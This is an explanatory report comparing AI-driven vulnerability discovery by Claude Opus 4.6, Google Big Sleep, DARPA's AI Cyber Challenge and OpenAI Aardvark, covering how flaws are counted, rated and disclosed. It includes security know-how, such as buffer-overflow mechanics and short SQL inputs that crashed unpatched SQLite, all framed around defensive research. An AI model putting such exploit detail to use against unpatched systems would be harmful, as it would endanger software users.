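# Claude Opus 4.6's open-source bug findings compared with Google Big Sleep, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and OpenAI Aardvark

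## The four efforts and how software flaws are found and counted

On 5 February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a large language model, and announced that the model had found more than 500 high-severity security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Axios first reported the news in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), and Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers who ran the tests, published the details the same day. Google, the US defence research agency DARPA and OpenAI had all published similar work since 2024. How 500 compares with their results depends on what each of them counted, because a single round of bug-finding yields several different totals, all correct.

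Big Sleep is a research agent that Google Project Zero, the company's team of vulnerability researchers, built with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind from an earlier framework named Naptime. Project Zero reported Big Sleep's first real-world finding in autumn 2024 (Google Project Zero, 2024). The AI Cyber Challenge, or AIxCC, was a competition that DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. The teams built "cyber reasoning systems", fully automatic programs that had to find and repair flaws. DARPA announced the winners in August 2025 (*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

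OpenAI opened its product Aardvark to selected partners in October 2025. At that point it was an agent, running on GPT-5, that watched a codebase and checked each change. According to a later note on OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, it has been called Codex Security since March 2026. Anthropic's February exercise tested a model rather than a product. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated computer, ordinary programming tools and copies of open-source projects, and looked at what flaws it could find.

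### What a vulnerability is

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do harm. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program keeps the international public list of these flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) describes the harm as damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone reads data they should not, alters it, or makes the system unavailable. A flaw with no security impact is a plain bug. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers, who accept or reject reports and patches for a project, do not yet know about. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for the 500 vulnerabilities.

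Much of the work on automatic bug-finding concerns memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The classic case is the buffer overflow. Suppose a C program sets aside a buffer, 10 bytes of memory, for a customer's name. The next two bytes hold the customer's access level, which is 0 for an ordinary user and 1 for an administrator. C does not automatically check that the name fits in the buffer, and the programmer forgot to add a check.

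| Name sent to the program | Bytes 1 to 10 (name) | Bytes 11 and 12 (access level) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexandria (10 bytes) | Alexandria | 0, unchanged |
| Constantinos (12 bytes) | Constantin | the letters "os" |
| An attacker's 12 bytes | AAAAAAAAAA | 1 |

The name "Alexandria" fits. "Constantinos" spills two letters onto the access level, and the program may then crash or continue with a nonsensical value. An attacker who chooses those last two bytes carefully can become an administrator. In *Eliminating Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI list data corruption, crashes and unauthorised code execution among the results, and call these flaws "unforgivable" because the remedies are so well known. If the names come only from a file that the administrator types in, the same overflow is probably just a bug rather than a vulnerability, since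 no attacker can reach it. People who count flaws constantly have to make such judgements.

### Fuzzing and its blind spots

Fuzzing means testing a program by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to one part of the software, such as the routine that reads names. The fuzzer can't test code that no harness reaches, however long it runs.

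Testers who looked only for crashes would miss some cases like that of Constantinos, because the program may keep running. They therefore compile the software with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory and reports the error. AddressSanitizer, a common sanitizer, surrounds each buffer with forbidden bytes and reports an error if the program touches them. It works equally well for checking a flaw that a person or an AI model has reported.

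Many fuzzers also track coverage, the share of the code's lines or branches that their inputs have run. (A branch is a point where the program does one thing or another.) When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries slightly altered versions, which helps it work deeper into the program. But line and branch coverage record only that a piece of code has run, not what ran before it. For example, a program might have 20 commands and a flaw that appears only after one particular series of ten. Once the fuzzer has tried every command, it may have full coverage, and coverage then can't show when it has nine of the ten steps right. There are 20¹⁰ possible series of ten commands, about ten trillion, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take more than 300 years.

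Carlini and colleagues likewise argue that a flaw that needs a very specific sequence of operations can survive tests that cover every line and branch. Google Project Zero adds that text formats such as database queries pose another difficulty, because most generated inputs break the grammar and the program rejects them immediately.

### Language-model agents

A human researcher gets around this problem by reading the code and working out which ten commands to send. A language model can also read code, but on its own it only produces text. An agent is a language model with tools. A surrounding program runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to the model, and this repeats until the model reports a finding or stops without one. Big Sleep's tools include a code browser and a debugger, which lets the agent observe software closely as it runs and pause it at a chosen line. The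 agent starts with a guess about where the programmer made a mistake, writes an input to test it, and runs that input in the debugger. If nothing happens, the agent revises the input or the guess.

The scaffold is the purpose-built software and prompts that direct the model's work. Scaffolds differ a great deal, and so does the share of the work that the model does. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AIxCC finalists, describes one system that leaves bug-finding mostly to conventional fuzzers and uses language models to supply starting inputs, and another that centers on the bugs its models suspect. OpenAI built Aardvark to work without fuzzing. Claude Opus 4.6 had fuzzers among its tools, but no custom scaffold or special instructions. The number of flaws found in any of these efforts therefore reflects both the model and the tools and prompts it was given.

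Models also report flaws that don't exist. Carlini and colleagues describe these hallucinated reports as a growing burden on open-source developers, who must read each one before dismissing it. The best protection is a proof of concept, an input or script that triggers the flaw and so shows it is real. AIxCC called this a "proof of vulnerability".

### From candidate to public record

Several parties handle a suspected flaw before it enters the public record, and people can count flaws at any step. The figures below are for a hypothetical team that runs an agent on a few dozen open-source projects.

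| Stage | What has happened | Invented count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate | The model suspects a flaw; no person has checked it | 1,000 |
| Reproduced | A proof of concept triggers the flaw | 600 |
| Validated | An expert has reviewed the flaw and judged it real | 300 |
| Reported | The maintainer has received a report | 200 |
| Accepted | The maintainer agrees that it is a vulnerability | 120 |
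| Patched | The project's code contains a fix | 60 |
| Given a CVE or GHSA | The flaw has a public identifier | 20 |

The team could truthfully announce 1,000 candidates, 300 validated flaws or 20 flaws with public identifiers. Headlines tend to omit which of these was counted. Anthropic's count of 500 belongs in the third row because Carlini and colleagues described the flaws as found and validated, and had only begun to report them.

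Real counts do not fit the table neatly. Anthropic now tracks its findings on a public dashboard, and *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a finding as "acknowledged" once a maintainer responds to the report, even if the maintainer has not accepted the finding. Some findings go straight to the maintainer without expert review, occasionally at the maintainer's request. A patch in the project's code does not mean that users have installed it. A steep drop from one row to the next does not prove that the model was wrong either. Anthropic (2026) describes human triage (checking a report, removing duplicates and rating severity) as the bottleneck, with many confirmed flaws not yet reported.

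Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the CVE identifiers in the last row. The CVE Program's rules give the first opportunity to the authority closest to the product, often its supplier. Flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate identifiers, while a flaw in code that several products share gets one. A GHSA identifies a GitHub Security Advisory. GitHub's *Repository security advisories* explains that maintainers on the code-hosting site can discuss and fix a flaw in private, publish an advisory, and ask GitHub for a CVE as well. A flaw may therefore have both identifiers, or neither if its maintainer shipped the fix without an advisory. It may also get an identifier before a fix exists. The figure of 500 counts validated findings, not public identifiers, so it shouldn't be read as a little over 1 per cent of the more than 40,000 CVEs that OpenAI says were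 reported in 2024.

The rows also differ in disclosure timing. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and gives the maintainers time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing details. With a 90-day deadline, a flaw reported on 5 February 2026 could stay private until 6 May, so an outsider who searched the public lists in March would have found few of the 500 even if every one was genuine. Practice varies, and the CVE Program prescribes no particular policy. OpenAI avoids rigid timelines. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps Anthropic's 90-day deadline for reports sent before 1 January 2027. For reports sent from that date, Anthropic aims to publish within 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or when a patch is released, if sooner. It would generally withhold full technical details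 for another 30 days after the patch so that users can install it.

### Recall and true positive rate

Suppose the invented team's experts reviewed 400 of the 1,000 candidates and judged 300 to be real. The true positive rate, which statisticians call precision, is 300 out of 400, or 75 per cent. It shows how much of the reviewers' time went on false alarms. It is a poor estimate of the rate among the 600 unreviewed candidates, especially if the team sent its most promising ones for review first.

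The rate also depends on which findings count as true. Anthropic's dashboard counts duplicates of known flaws and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address because, for instance, the code is not typically reachable. If 100 of the team's 300 validated findings fell into these two groups (which would explain why it reported only 200), a maintainer who cared only about new flaws worth fixing would put the rate for the same list at 50 per cent.

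Recall is the share of known flaws that a tool finds. If a program contains 50 known flaws and the tool finds 40, its recall is 80 per cent. A tool can score well on one measure and badly on the other. Flagging every line of a program gives perfect recall but a true positive rate near zero, and a tool that reports only one obvious flaw has a perfect true positive rate but misses almost all the rest.

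Calculating recall requires a list of flaws known to be in the code. Testers either use old flaws whose location they know or plant synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that the AIxCC organisers wrote most of their synthetic flaws by hand, modelled on historical ones, so that the flaws could not have been in the language models' training data. OpenAI likewise tested Aardvark's recall on code with known and planted flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in real software, so nobody can calculate recall for the search that produced the 500. Planted flaws are also an imperfect test, because they may be easier or harder to find than the ones programmers leave by accident.

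### Severity ratings

"High-severity" usually refers to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by the non-profit FIRST and scores flaws from 0 to 10 based on their features. In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 to 10.0 is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, describes CVSS as "not a measure of risk", and the database's base score covers only a flaw's innate characteristics. A 9.8 in a program that hardly anyone runs may matter less than a 6.5 in a popular browser. Missing information can also raise a score, because the database's analysts assume the worst. They give a flaw published with no details a 10.0.

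Several parties may rate the severity of the same flaw. Anthropic's dashboard can show three assessments: Claude's from its first analysis, one from the outside security firm that reviewed the finding, and the maintainer's, if there is one. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, Anthropic's policy is generally to defer to the maintainer. The authority that assigns a CVE number can also give the flaw a score. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to add its own score to every CVE. After CVE submissions rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, it stopped routinely doing so on 15 April 2026 for CVEs the authority had already scored (NIST, 2026), so many CVEs now have only the authority's score. The "high" rating in Anthropic's February announcement came from the finder's side, when maintainers had only begun to receive the reports.

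## Google Big Sleep, 2024 to 2025: from one SQLite flaw to twenty reported flaws

Google reported the first flaw found by Big Sleep in November 2024 and a batch of 20 in August 2025. In between, it used the agent to identify a flaw that attackers were apparently preparing to exploit. For each of the first two finds, people gave the agent a hint about where to look, so how much credit it deserves depends partly on how good the hints were.

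### Project Naptime

Big Sleep began in mid-2023 as Project Naptime, named for the hope that it might one day let Google's vulnerability researchers nap while it did their jobs. Two of those researchers, Glazunov and Brand (2024), described it in June 2024. They were partly responding to Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that gave language models short programs with synthetic vulnerabilities and asked for an input that would trigger them. Even the best models did badly. Glazunov and Brand thought the test was unrealistically hard because a model received a whole source file and had to reply with only the answer, so it couldn't reason in writing or run the program.

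Naptime gave the model four tools:

- The code browser shows the source of any function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
- The Python tool runs scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The model can use it for calculations and for building inputs that have to be exact to the byte.
- The debugger runs the program on an input and shows the values at chosen lines. The team compiled the target with AddressSanitizer to catch memory errors.
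- The reporter ends an attempt. When the model uses it to announce success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed. The model can also use it to give up.

The automatic check made it practical for Glazunov and Brand to run many independent attempts, each of up to 16 steps, and let the controller pick out any that worked. They had hoped that a model would consider several theories within one attempt, but this proved very inefficient.

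The table shows their average scores for GPT-4 Turbo, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. A score of 1 means the model solved every test.

| Test | Plain prompt, 1 attempt | Plain prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

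Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement of up to 20 times, from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00, but that compares a single attempt with ten or more. With 20 attempts on each side, the gain is fivefold on buffer overflows and less than twofold on the harder test. (The second row uses AddressSanitizer throughout and excludes an accidental shortcut that had let models easily crash many of the test programs.) The tools did little for weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on buffer overflows after 20 attempts rose from 0.19 to 0.21, partly because the model wasn't told in the prompt that there was a vulnerability to exploit, and partly because smaller models struggled to use several tools in the right order.

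The researchers thought these tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter to a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could always reach by typing an input, whereas in a large real project, much of a researcher's work is deciding where to look and what an attacker can control.

### Starting from earlier changes

Variant analysis partly solves the problem of where to look by starting from a flaw that has already been fixed and searching for similar ones that haven't. A programmer who forgot a check in one function may well have forgotten it in another, and a patch sometimes blocks only one of several ways to trigger the same flaw.

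By autumn 2024 Naptime had become Big Sleep, and Google Project Zero explained why the team preferred to start from an earlier bug rather than run an open-ended search. Attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, so fuzzing was evidently not catching them. The team also thought the task suited the language models of the day, because an earlier bug gives the agent a concrete theory that there is probably a similar one nearby. However, an agent that does well with this starting point may do much worse without it, which limits what its success proves.

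The team chose SQLite, an open-source database engine built into many applications, for its first extensive trial on real software. Team Atlanta, a competitor in DARPA's challenge, had recently found a less serious bug there. The researchers collected recent commits (recorded changes to the code) and removed the trivial ones by hand. They gave the agent a commit's description and the lines it had changed, and asked it to look for related problems that remained in the current code. This was a loose form of variant analysis, because the commits were ordinary changes rather than known security fixes.

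### The first SQLite flaw

The flaw that the agent found comes from how SQLite records the conditions in a database query, such as a request for only those rows in which a column equals 5. SQLite stores each condition in a small structure, where a field named iColumn holds the column's number, counting from 0. But SQLite also uses −1 in this field as a sentinel, a special value outside the normal range, to mean the row's ID. Any code that reads iColumn therefore has to handle a negative number.

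The flaw was in the function seriesBestIndex, which is part of generate_series, a virtual table whose rows SQLite calculates on demand from a start, a stop and a step. The function subtracts 1 from iColumn and uses the result as an index into an array of seven elements, numbered 0 to 6.

| Condition applies to | iColumn | Position in the array | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0 | Correct |
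| Stop | 2 | 1 | Correct |
| Step | 3 | 2 | Correct |
| Row ID | −1 | −2 | SQLite writes to memory before the array |

This is a buffer underflow, a write that lands before the start of a buffer instead of running past the end as "Constantinos" did. In the researchers' tests, the stray write damaged a pointer, a value that holds the memory address of the condition the program is working on. The program uses that pointer again on its next pass through the loop, and the team judged that an attacker could probably exploit this. The damage depends on how SQLite is compiled. The agent's copy was a debug build, which contained an assertion, a check that stops the program if the position is not 0, 1 or 2. Release builds omit the assertion and keep running.

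The agent, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached this function indirectly, starting from a large commit that had changed how SQLite handles conditions shared between the two sides of an OR. It hypothesized that the new code handled some conditions incorrectly, but was vague about which ones. After reading the relevant functions, it adapted a test from the commit and ran it in the debugger.

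The test failed because it needed a module named TCL, which the team's copy of SQLite did not include. The agent worked this out from the error message, searched the source code for available virtual tables, and chose generate_series. When the agent queried that table, SQLite ran the code the agent suspected, then crashed in seriesBestIndex.

So the agent had found a slightly different bug from the one it was looking for, only loosely related to the original commit. Google Project Zero points out that this often happens to human researchers too. The agent's explanations improved a good deal once it had a crash to explain. It traced the failure to the −1 and wrote a query for exactly that case:

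`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`

The query generates the numbers from 1 to 10 and selects the row whose ID is 1. It crashed the program again, and the agent's closing summary was almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

The model's familiarity with SQLite probably helped. In other runs it often went straight to generate_series without checking which tables existed, and the researchers said it seemed more familiar with SQLite than they were. It might not have had that advantage in a more obscure project.

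The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had reached an official release. The team announced the find on 1 November. The programmer Willison (2024) thought the announcement's key insight was that language models are well suited to checking for variants. Google Project Zero believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software, though Google acknowledged, as ITPro reported, that other AI tools had already found other kinds of vulnerability. The team described one successful run but did not say how many runs found nothing, so the case shows that the agent could find such a flaw but not how often it would.

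### The comparison with fuzzing

SQLite's developers test it heavily and Google's OSS-Fuzz service fuzzes it continuously, but both missed a flaw that a single line could trigger. The researchers found that the fuzzing harnesses were largely responsible. OSS-Fuzz used one that left out generate_series, and another contained a version of seriesBestIndex from before the flaw. A configuration for AFL, a well-known fuzzer, covered the same program the agent had tested, but few people seemed to use it.

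The researchers then tried to find the flaw with AFL. They ran it on the right program for 150 CPU-hours, with starting inputs that included the words "generate_series" and "rowid", but it did not find the flaw. They also tried to make the task easier, for instance by adding the necessary keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary. It still seemed that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if one of its starting inputs was already very close to the right query. Coverage was a poor guide here, as in the earlier example of the ten commands.

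This was a fairly weak test of fuzzing, because a 32-core machine gets through 150 CPU-hours in under five hours and AFL is badly suited to SQL. The team called its results "highly experimental" and thought a fuzzer designed for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities, but it did not report testing one. Still, the agent found a flaw that years of existing tests had missed, partly because it could choose its own way into the code and wasn't limited to what a harness covered.

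### CVE-2025-6965 and the planned attack

Google's next publicised find was also in SQLite, but this time the hint came from evidence about attackers. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, announced on 15 July 2025 that Big Sleep had discovered a critical vulnerability known only to "threat actors". Walker added that Google had predicted attackers would soon use the flaw and had stopped them beforehand.

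A Google spokesperson said in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day, but could not identify the vulnerability. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), who leads Google Threat Intelligence, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that without the agent, a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand to find the vulnerability, while knowing that an attack was close. This suggests that the agent's task was to compare versions of SQLite, although Google released no log comparable to the detailed one for the 2024 find.

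People therefore contributed more here than the word "discovered" implies. They established that a flaw existed and was worth urgent effort, and their clues narrowed the search. In the flaw's public record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), Google accordingly names Vlad Stolyarov of its Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

Like the first flaw, this one involves a number that unexpectedly turns negative. It affects aggregate queries, which summarise many rows, for example by adding them up. SQLite numbers the columns that such a query mentions. It held this number in 32 bits but then copied it into 16 bits, where the largest possible value is 32,767, so 32,768 became −32,768. According to Google's advisory, which the Oracle engineer Coopersmith passed on to a public mailing list, SQLite then used the negative number as a position in an array,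 so it read and then wrote outside the array, which corrupted memory.

An attacker needs to make SQLite run a query with more than 32,767 column references. SQLite's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News, limits the danger to attackers who can inject their own SQL statements. This may be why the severity ratings differ. Walker called the flaw critical, but Google scored it 7.2 in the CVE record, which is a high rating. Red Hat rated it "Important" rather than "Critical" in *CVE-2025-6965* because the conditions for triggering it are relatively constrained.

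SQLite's developers again acted quickly. Google's advisory dates the report to 28 June 2025 and the fix to 30 June. The fix may have come sooner, since Coopersmith notes that SQLite lists the flaw as fixed in version 3.50.2, released on 28 June.

Google said it believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent "to directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild", meaning in a real attack. Outsiders can confirm the flaw and the fix, but the only source for the planned attack is Google, which would not tell The Record who the attackers were or what clues they had left. CISA's entry in the CVE record, dated April 2026, lists a proof of concept for the flaw but no active exploitation. We would expect that whether Google stopped the attack in time or the attackers were further from using the flaw than Google believed.

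### Twenty flaws in August 2025

On 4 August 2025 Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security, announced 20 more vulnerabilities. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, they came from a large-scale run of the agent, and this time Google was not working from a tip about an attack. The affected software included FFmpeg (which plays and converts audio and video), the image converter ImageMagick and the Redis database. The agent also found flaws in a JavaScript engine, a set of printer filters, a graphics layer and a program for transforming XML files.

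The agent worked more independently than it had in July. Dataconomy quotes Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra as saying that Big Sleep found and reproduced every flaw without human intervention, and that a human expert was involved before Google reported them. Because Google had already reported these flaws, they were further along the path from candidate to public record than Anthropic's 500 were on the day they were announced. Maintainers had not yet fixed them, and Google kept the details confidential, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*.

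We can infer little about the agent's accuracy from the published number because experts filtered the findings first. Samra's statement covers the flaws that Google reported, but calculating a true positive rate would also require the number of findings that the experts rejected. Big Sleep would have been very accurate if they rejected five, whereas most of its findings would have been wrong if they rejected 500.

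All 20 flaws had the same fix priority, P2, but their likely impact ranged from low to high. Google lists Big Sleep's reports on a public issue tracker, and the list grew after the announcement. PiunikaWeb (2025) described entries for flaws that Google reported to FFmpeg in mid-August and September, most of them of low or medium severity. PiunikaWeb counts these among the 20, but they are dated after Adkins's announcement, so at least some of them are probably new. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues in open source* also refers to the 20 as a first batch, so the figure is best read as a minimum for Big Sleep's total.

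Big Sleep's reported flaws rose from one to 20 in nine months, probably in part because the agent improved. Royal Hansen, a vice president of engineering at Google, called the results "a new frontier in automated vulnerability discovery". But a bigger search could account for a large part of the increase. The 2024 experiment covered a single project, which people had already tested unusually well, while the 2025 run covered many. To tell how much the agent itself improved, we would need to know how much code it examined each time and how much computing power it used.

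### The dispute with FFmpeg

Some recipients of these reports were unhappy about them. Volunteers write almost all of FFmpeg, although Chrome, Firefox and YouTube depend on it. Long before Big Sleep, Google spent two years fuzzing FFmpeg in several dozen rounds, most of which produced fewer crashes than the one before (Google, 2014). The project's maintainer, Michael Niedermayer, submitted the first fix in January 2012.

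The argument of late 2025 started over a much more obscure bug that Big Sleep had found in FFmpeg's code for Smush, a video format the games company LucasArts used in the 1990s. Rudra (2025), in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, reports that it affected the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. FFmpeg's developers patched it, then publicly dismissed the finding as "CVE slop" and asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to "run AI to find security issues in people's hobby code" and then expect volunteers to fix them. According to PiunikaWeb, Google's reports had come without patches.

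The developers also faced a public deadline. In July 2025 Willis (2025) had announced a trial policy for Google Project Zero that also applied to Big Sleep. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google would publish the name of the project and the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline would expire. The week begins when Google files the report, and the early notice contains no technical details. Jacobs, in *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, makes the policy sound harsher than it is by writing that researchers must disclose a vulnerability within a week of discovering it.

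Google published its case for the policy before the quarrel. Willis argued that a software fix often takes a long time to reach the products that contain the software, and that early notice lets the makers of those products watch for the fix. The argument fits FFmpeg well, because so many other programs include it. Willis accepted that the notices could bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to some suppliers, but thought the benefits of a single, transparent policy outweighed this. These arguments don't answer the volunteers' main complaint, which was about who does the work, since a company can announce its reports early and still send a patch with each one.

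The Smush bug was more worth reporting than the age of Rebel Assault II suggests, because an attacker can send a malformed Smush file to any program that passes strangers' files to FFmpeg with the Smush decoder switched on. Google rated the flaw as medium impact. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard defended Google, arguing that publishing information about vulnerabilities is a public good even when it temporarily adds to maintainers' work.

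Still, a maintainer has to deal with every report, including those about code that hardly anyone uses. Jacobs gives the example of Nick Wellnhofer, who stepped down as maintainer of libxml2, a library found in nearly every operating system and browser. Wellnhofer blamed the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay. Jacobs does not link those reports to Big Sleep, but an agent that can find 20 flaws in a run could easily add to the number maintainers have to handle.

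Google has kept the policy and put some money towards the problem. Google Project Zero was still adding to the list of its own reports in *Reporting Transparency* in November 2026. The Chrome security team, which now uses Big Sleep to check changes to the browser, wrote in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) that Google and other donors had given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega to help maintainers respond quickly to vulnerability reports. Google was also a founding member of Akrites, a project that offers maintainers a central clearinghouse for such reports and a team to respond to security incidents.

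## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025: automatic systems on a measured test

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted most of the flaws in copies of real open-source projects, so they could count the flaws that the competing systems missed as well as the ones they found. Google could count only the flaws that Big Sleep found in real software. The challenge's semifinal was in August 2024 and its final was in August 2025.

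### Rules and scoring

The semifinal cut 42 entrants to seven finalists. Each finalist had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, according to Zhang and colleagues, who studied the finalists' code and the organisers' database. The final ran for about 143 hours. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching agents, points out that teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, so any failure could stop a system from running.

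The final had 48 scored challenges, which the organisers built from 24 projects in C and Java. All of them used the format of Google's OSS-Fuzz service, so the systems had ready-made fuzzing harnesses. In 16 challenges, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, it had six hours and a set of recent changes to examine, a hint similar to the one Google gave Big Sleep in 2024. These changes contained 30 of the 63 planted flaws.

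The systems could earn points for four kinds of submission:

| Submission | What the system supplies | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A fix that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF assessment | A verdict on whether a static-analysis warning is right | 0.5 to 1 |
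| Bundle | A link between proofs, patches and warnings that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Static analysis examines code without running it, and SARIF is a standard file format for the resulting warnings. The organisers sent out 13 such warnings during the final, and five were false.

The organisers based the points on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A patch earned more than a proof because it solved the problem, while a wrong bundle lost points because it would mislead the developer. A last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one.

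They also reduced a team's points on each challenge according to the share of its submissions that were wrong. A team lost almost nothing if 10 per cent were wrong, 6 per cent of its points if half were wrong, and 13 per cent if 60 per cent were wrong. These reductions match the share of wrong submissions raised to the fourth power (0.5⁴ is about 0.06).

In the semifinal, a team could score with a patch only if its own system had also proved the flaw existed. This held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them, so in the final the organisers tested each patch against every team's proofs. A patch that blocked its own team's proof could still fail if a rival had found another way to trigger the flaw.

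Because every team faced the same tasks and deadlines with the same budget, the organisers could compare time and cost as well as recall.

### The semifinal and the SQLite bug

For the semifinal, the organisers planted flaws in the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, SQLite, Jenkins (which automates building and testing software) and Apache Tika (which extracts text from documents). DARPA (2024) reported that the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 of them, 11 in C and four in Java. Carney, DARPA's programme manager, says in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that 59 flaws were planted, so the systems found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent.

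Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also found a bug in SQLite that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* explains that it was in FTS5, SQLite's text-search module. A user can set options for the search as pairs, each with a name and a value, and the faulty code read the list two items at a time. This command supplies a name with no value:

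`CREATE VIRTUAL TABLE t USING fts5(s, tokenize='trigram case_sensitive');`

The code read the name "case_sensitive", then looked for its value one place beyond the end of the list. SQLite had reserved spare memory there and filled it with zeros. The program treated the zero as a memory address, tried to read from it, and crashed.

Atlantis took about 15 minutes to build the software, write a patch and test it. Its patch returned an error if the value was missing. SQLite's developers instead made the code reject any leftover item. They also added the check to two similar functions, which turned out to have one already.

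Team Atlanta admits that human researchers might call the bug trivial, and the semifinal gave no points for real bugs. But the find inspired Google Project Zero to try Big Sleep on SQLite.

### Four ways to build a system

All seven finalists ran many fuzzers in parallel, and most used language models to get the fuzzers past difficult points. Six teams had models write Python scripts that generated starting inputs. Five also built agents that tried to write a proof of vulnerability directly, and passed the agents' attempts to the fuzzers. This helps because a fuzzer can find the small change that makes an almost correct input work. Teams varied greatly in how much of the work they gave to models.

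Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, built Atlantis. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team's principle was to include any technique that finds something the others miss. Atlantis had several independent bug-finding modules and eight patching agents. It was the only system to use concolic execution, which runs the program on a real input, records the conditions that the input met at each branch, and calculates a new input that would take a different branch.

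The security company Trail of Bits relied more on its engineers' judgement. They divided the work of their system, Buttercup, into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools fell short. They avoided expensive reasoning models because they believed mid-priced ones could handle small, well-defined tasks. When Buttercup repairs a flaw, one agent diagnoses the cause, a second plans the fix, a third writes it, and a fourth reviews failed attempts.

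RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, starts with a static-analysis tool that produces thousands of suspected flaws, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), and language-model agents then discard the unlikely ones. For the rest, one agent works out how to reach the suspicious code and another how to trigger the flaw. Theori (2025) says that RoboDuck was the only finalist with a full pipeline for producing proofs without fuzzing or related techniques.

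The team called All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain relied most heavily on models. Its system, FuzzingBrain, used 23 strategies, each in its own Python script, and models had written more than 90 per cent of the code. Trail of Bits, which had interviewed the team but not yet seen the code, estimated that about 90 per cent of FuzzingBrain's proofs came directly from model reasoning, with thousands of agents working at once and fuzzing as a fallback.

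### Results of the final

The seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Reported percentages vary because DARPA changed the total. On the day of the awards, Carney said there were 70 known vulnerabilities, and CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* used percentages based on that number. DARPA later corrected the total to 63 after a review by the competition's administrator, and its partner agency, ARPA-H, made the same correction in *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. Neither agency explains what the seven vulnerabilities removed from the count were.

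| Total used | Found | Patched | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | 54, or 77% | 43, or 61% | Carney, CyberScoop |
| 63 | 54, or 86% | 43, or 68% | DARPA, as corrected |

This report uses the corrected figures, which match Zhang and colleagues' count of 63 planted flaws. DARPA's article wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified". The systems patched 68 per cent of all the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those they found.

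In the semifinal, the systems had patched 15 of the 22 flaws they found, or 68 per cent. Most of the year's improvement therefore came from finding more flaws rather than patching a larger share of them. The average time to patch also fell, from two hours to 45 minutes. But the final used different projects and flaws, gave teams more freedom over their computing, and told the systems roughly where to find almost half the flaws, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better systems and models.

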